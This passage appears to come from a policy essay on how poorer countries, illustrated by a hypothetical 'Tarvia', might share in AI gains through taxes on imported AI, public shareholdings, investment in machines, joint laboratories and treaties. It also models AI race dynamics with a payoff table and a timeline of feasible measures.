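(b / (Θ × (1 − c)))^0.66

where *b* is the payment as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the government collects, and *c* is the share lost to running costs and compliance. Nayebi starts with American figures of 14.5% for Θ and 60% for *c*. AI then has to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as automation did before AI. If the government collects 33% instead, the threshold falls to 3.2.

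These thresholds are wrong. A government that collects 14.5% of what remains after costs, the American rate, gets 5.8% of AI income (0.145 × 0.4). To raise 11% of GDP, it would need AI income equal to 190% of GDP, so at these costs no improvement in AI would be enough. With 33% collection, AI income would still have to be 83% of GDP. Nayebi's conclusion that governments can't rely on better AI alone is therefore stronger than the paper suggests.

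Another problem for Tarvia is that most of the AI income arises abroad. Nayebi says collecting tax on payments to foreign suppliers may matter more for countries that import AI than the headline tax rate. A 15% tax on the $8 billion Tarvian firms pay these suppliers would raise $1.2 billion, though tax treaties often limit such taxes.

### Shares or machines

In one trade model, poorer countries would need to own about two-thirds of the world's AI to stop the gap widening. A government could buy shares in AI companies or help local firms buy machines, but the model does not distinguish between these kinds of ownership.

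Proenca favours investing in machines, because if robots drive growth, their owners will get rich. Exporting and getting finance are both becoming harder for poor countries, and he says the problem looks "close to hopeless" from a distance, so he concentrates on what makes individual firms invest. A Tarvian shoe factory might be willing to buy a robot but lack a loan, steady electricity or someone to repair it, and its government could help with each.

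He says some popular ideas miss this opportunity, including leaving everything to markets, relying on money sent home by workers abroad, and setting up funds to buy AI shares. Shares might pay Tarvia dividends, but they would not make a Tarvian factory more productive or teach anyone to run one.

The best argument for shares is that they work as insurance. They should pay most when AI companies are earning most, which is also when Tarvian call centres are likely to be losing customers. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal, based on the same reasoning, for an international body to buy AI shares and distribute the dividends. A country can also buy shares immediately, while many of the robots in Proenca's plan don't exist yet. Tarvia might therefore buy some shares now and sell them later to buy machines, though its savings would only cover a small stake.

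Buying machines takes money that private lenders may not provide at first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) divides investment in compute, data and algorithms into three stages. The first, which includes national data centres and basic research, offers little commercial return and needs long-term public money, such as government loans and grants. The second improves and tests what the first built, and the third expands it.

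The countries with large stakes in AI companies are mostly rich. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic. The American government already buys shares in private companies, and in June 2026 Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support buying shares in AI companies too, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman has proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to an American fund, Prospect reports. The income would go to the United States, not Tarvia, and no current rule would direct it to people harmed by AI.

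Prospect objects that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would hesitate to regulate the companies. The government could separate the fund's managers from the regulators, but the finance ministry would still want the dividends.

Stanford HAI describes another route, in which every new company puts 10% of its founding shares into a public fund. Founders would have little reason to resist because the shares are worth almost nothing at that point. But the fund would get nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already exist, so it would help mainly if human-level AI came late and from a company that doesn't exist yet.

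### Control over development

A country can tax AI and own shares in AI companies without having any say in how they develop it. Governments could gain a say by building a laboratory together, sharing its costs and voting on what it makes and who may use it. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) discusses how to design one.

Supporters often compare this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments signed its founding convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. But no private company was trying to build a better accelerator first, and CERN did not need to buy its main component from a rival.

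A joint AI laboratory would need many chips. Europe 2031 projects that all countries other than the United States and China will together have about 16% of the world's AI compute in 2031, roughly the same as China. But companies will already be using most of it, and American firms will own much of it. If the coalition could devote a tenth of that compute to one laboratory, the laboratory would have 1.6% of the world total.

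A coalition that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could bargain for more, because the leaders depend on them for chips, memory and lithography machines. But it would have to be willing to use that power against the United States, which protects some of its members. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence. They warn that on its present course Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and becoming economically marginal.

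No group of middle powers has built a joint frontier laboratory. They might more realistically maintain a good open-weight model together and run it in their own data centres, which would protect them against a sudden loss of access. As the World Bank says, countries do not need to build trillion-dollar models to benefit from AI.

Countries could also seek influence through treaties. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews many possible models, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that existing initiatives often rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Many countries have also been left out. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

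### Why leaders might share, and why they might race

Leading countries might share AI to win allies. The United States needs other governments to enforce its chip controls, and it could offer them good terms on AI in return. Sharing can also build markets, since a ministry that trains its staff on American models will probably keep paying for them. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems.

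Safety is another reason for leaders to share the gains. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the American government could use shared benefits to secure international agreements on AI. Countries could get access to AI in exchange for following safety rules, much as they got help with nuclear power in exchange for accepting limits on weapons. Rivals sometimes share when an accident would hurt both. For example, the United States gives China satellite-tracking data to help prevent collisions in space.

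A race makes this harder. Suppose two equally strong countries are competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If only one races, the chance is 15%, and the racer wins 80% of the time if there is no disaster. If both race, the chance is 30%. The table shows the average result for each country.

| | Winner keeps everything | Winner gives the loser 45% |
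|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 each | 47.5 each |
| One races | Racer 68, other 17 | Racer 45, other 40 |
| Both race | 35 each | 35 each |

When the winner keeps everything, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race and get 35 each, although they could have had 47.5 each if both had been careful. If each is certain that the winner will share, being careful becomes the better choice for both.

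But neither can be certain that the other would pay after winning, because the winner would have little need to and no court could make it. The record on foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income. Rivals might trust a payment in advance more than a promise, for example if each held shares in the other's AI companies from the start. Even that would not satisfy a government that feared military defeat, because money can't fully make up for a loss of security.

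What is shared also matters. Money for the loser of a race makes losing less painful, but chips and training methods improve a follower's chance of winning. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing chips and methods draws a follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Governments that want to slow a race should therefore prefer sharing income or finished services to sharing the means of developing AI.

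### What could be ready in time

Treaties can be very slow. In 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included a right to share in the benefits of science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that governments repeated that right in a covenant in 1966. The covenant took effect only in 1976, and the United States has never ratified it.

A fund can start much faster if donors are willing. In April 2001, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global fund to fight AIDS and other diseases, and the resulting Global Fund approved its first grants a year later. It responded to a visible emergency and did not require any country to give up a strategic advantage.

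The table gives rough estimates for work that begins in January 2027. The data-centre times come from Sytsma, and most of the others are judgments based on cases like these.

| Measure | Who has to agree | Time needed | Ready by end of 2028? | Ready by end of 2032? | Ready after 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper subscriptions | One company | Months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying AI shares | One government | Months | Yes, on a small scale | Yes | Yes |
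| Simple tax on imported AI | One government | 1–3 years | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Fund with willing donors | Several governments | 1–5 years | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Public data centre | One government and its chip suppliers | 1.25–5.5 years | Only if built quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Windfall clause | A company and its shareholders | Months to sign, unknown to pay | Signed but probably unpaid | Possibly paying | Possibly paying |
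| Token tax with reliable audits | Governments and cloud companies | 5 years or more | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Joint frontier laboratory | Many governments and their chip suppliers | 5–10 years | No | Possibly | Yes, if it can get chips |
| Robots widely used in poorer countries | Firms and lenders | Perhaps 10 years after rich countries | No | No | Possibly |
| Binding treaty that includes the United States and China | Nearly everyone | 10–30 years | No | Unlikely | Possibly |

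If human-level AI arrives by 2028, countries will have to rely mainly on measures that one company or government can take alone. Joint laboratories and robots for poorer countries are feasible only if it arrives later.

Measures to share income can start a few years after AI reaches human level. Coefficient Giving calls the period when leading economies speed up and others lag behind the "detachment window". In its central scenario, the leaders take 15 years to automate fully, so a tax that began in 2032 could still apply to most of the income from human-level AI that arrived in 2028. Protection against losing access is more urgent, because a supplier can cut off a hospital's access to AI in a day.

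Even taxes are better introduced early. Nayebi argues that governments should act before AI profits and contracts become entrenched. Agreements between rivals are also easier to reach early, while neither side knows who will win. Tarvia could introduce a low tax on payments for foreign AI in 2027, when its firms still spend little, and raise the rate if those payments grow.
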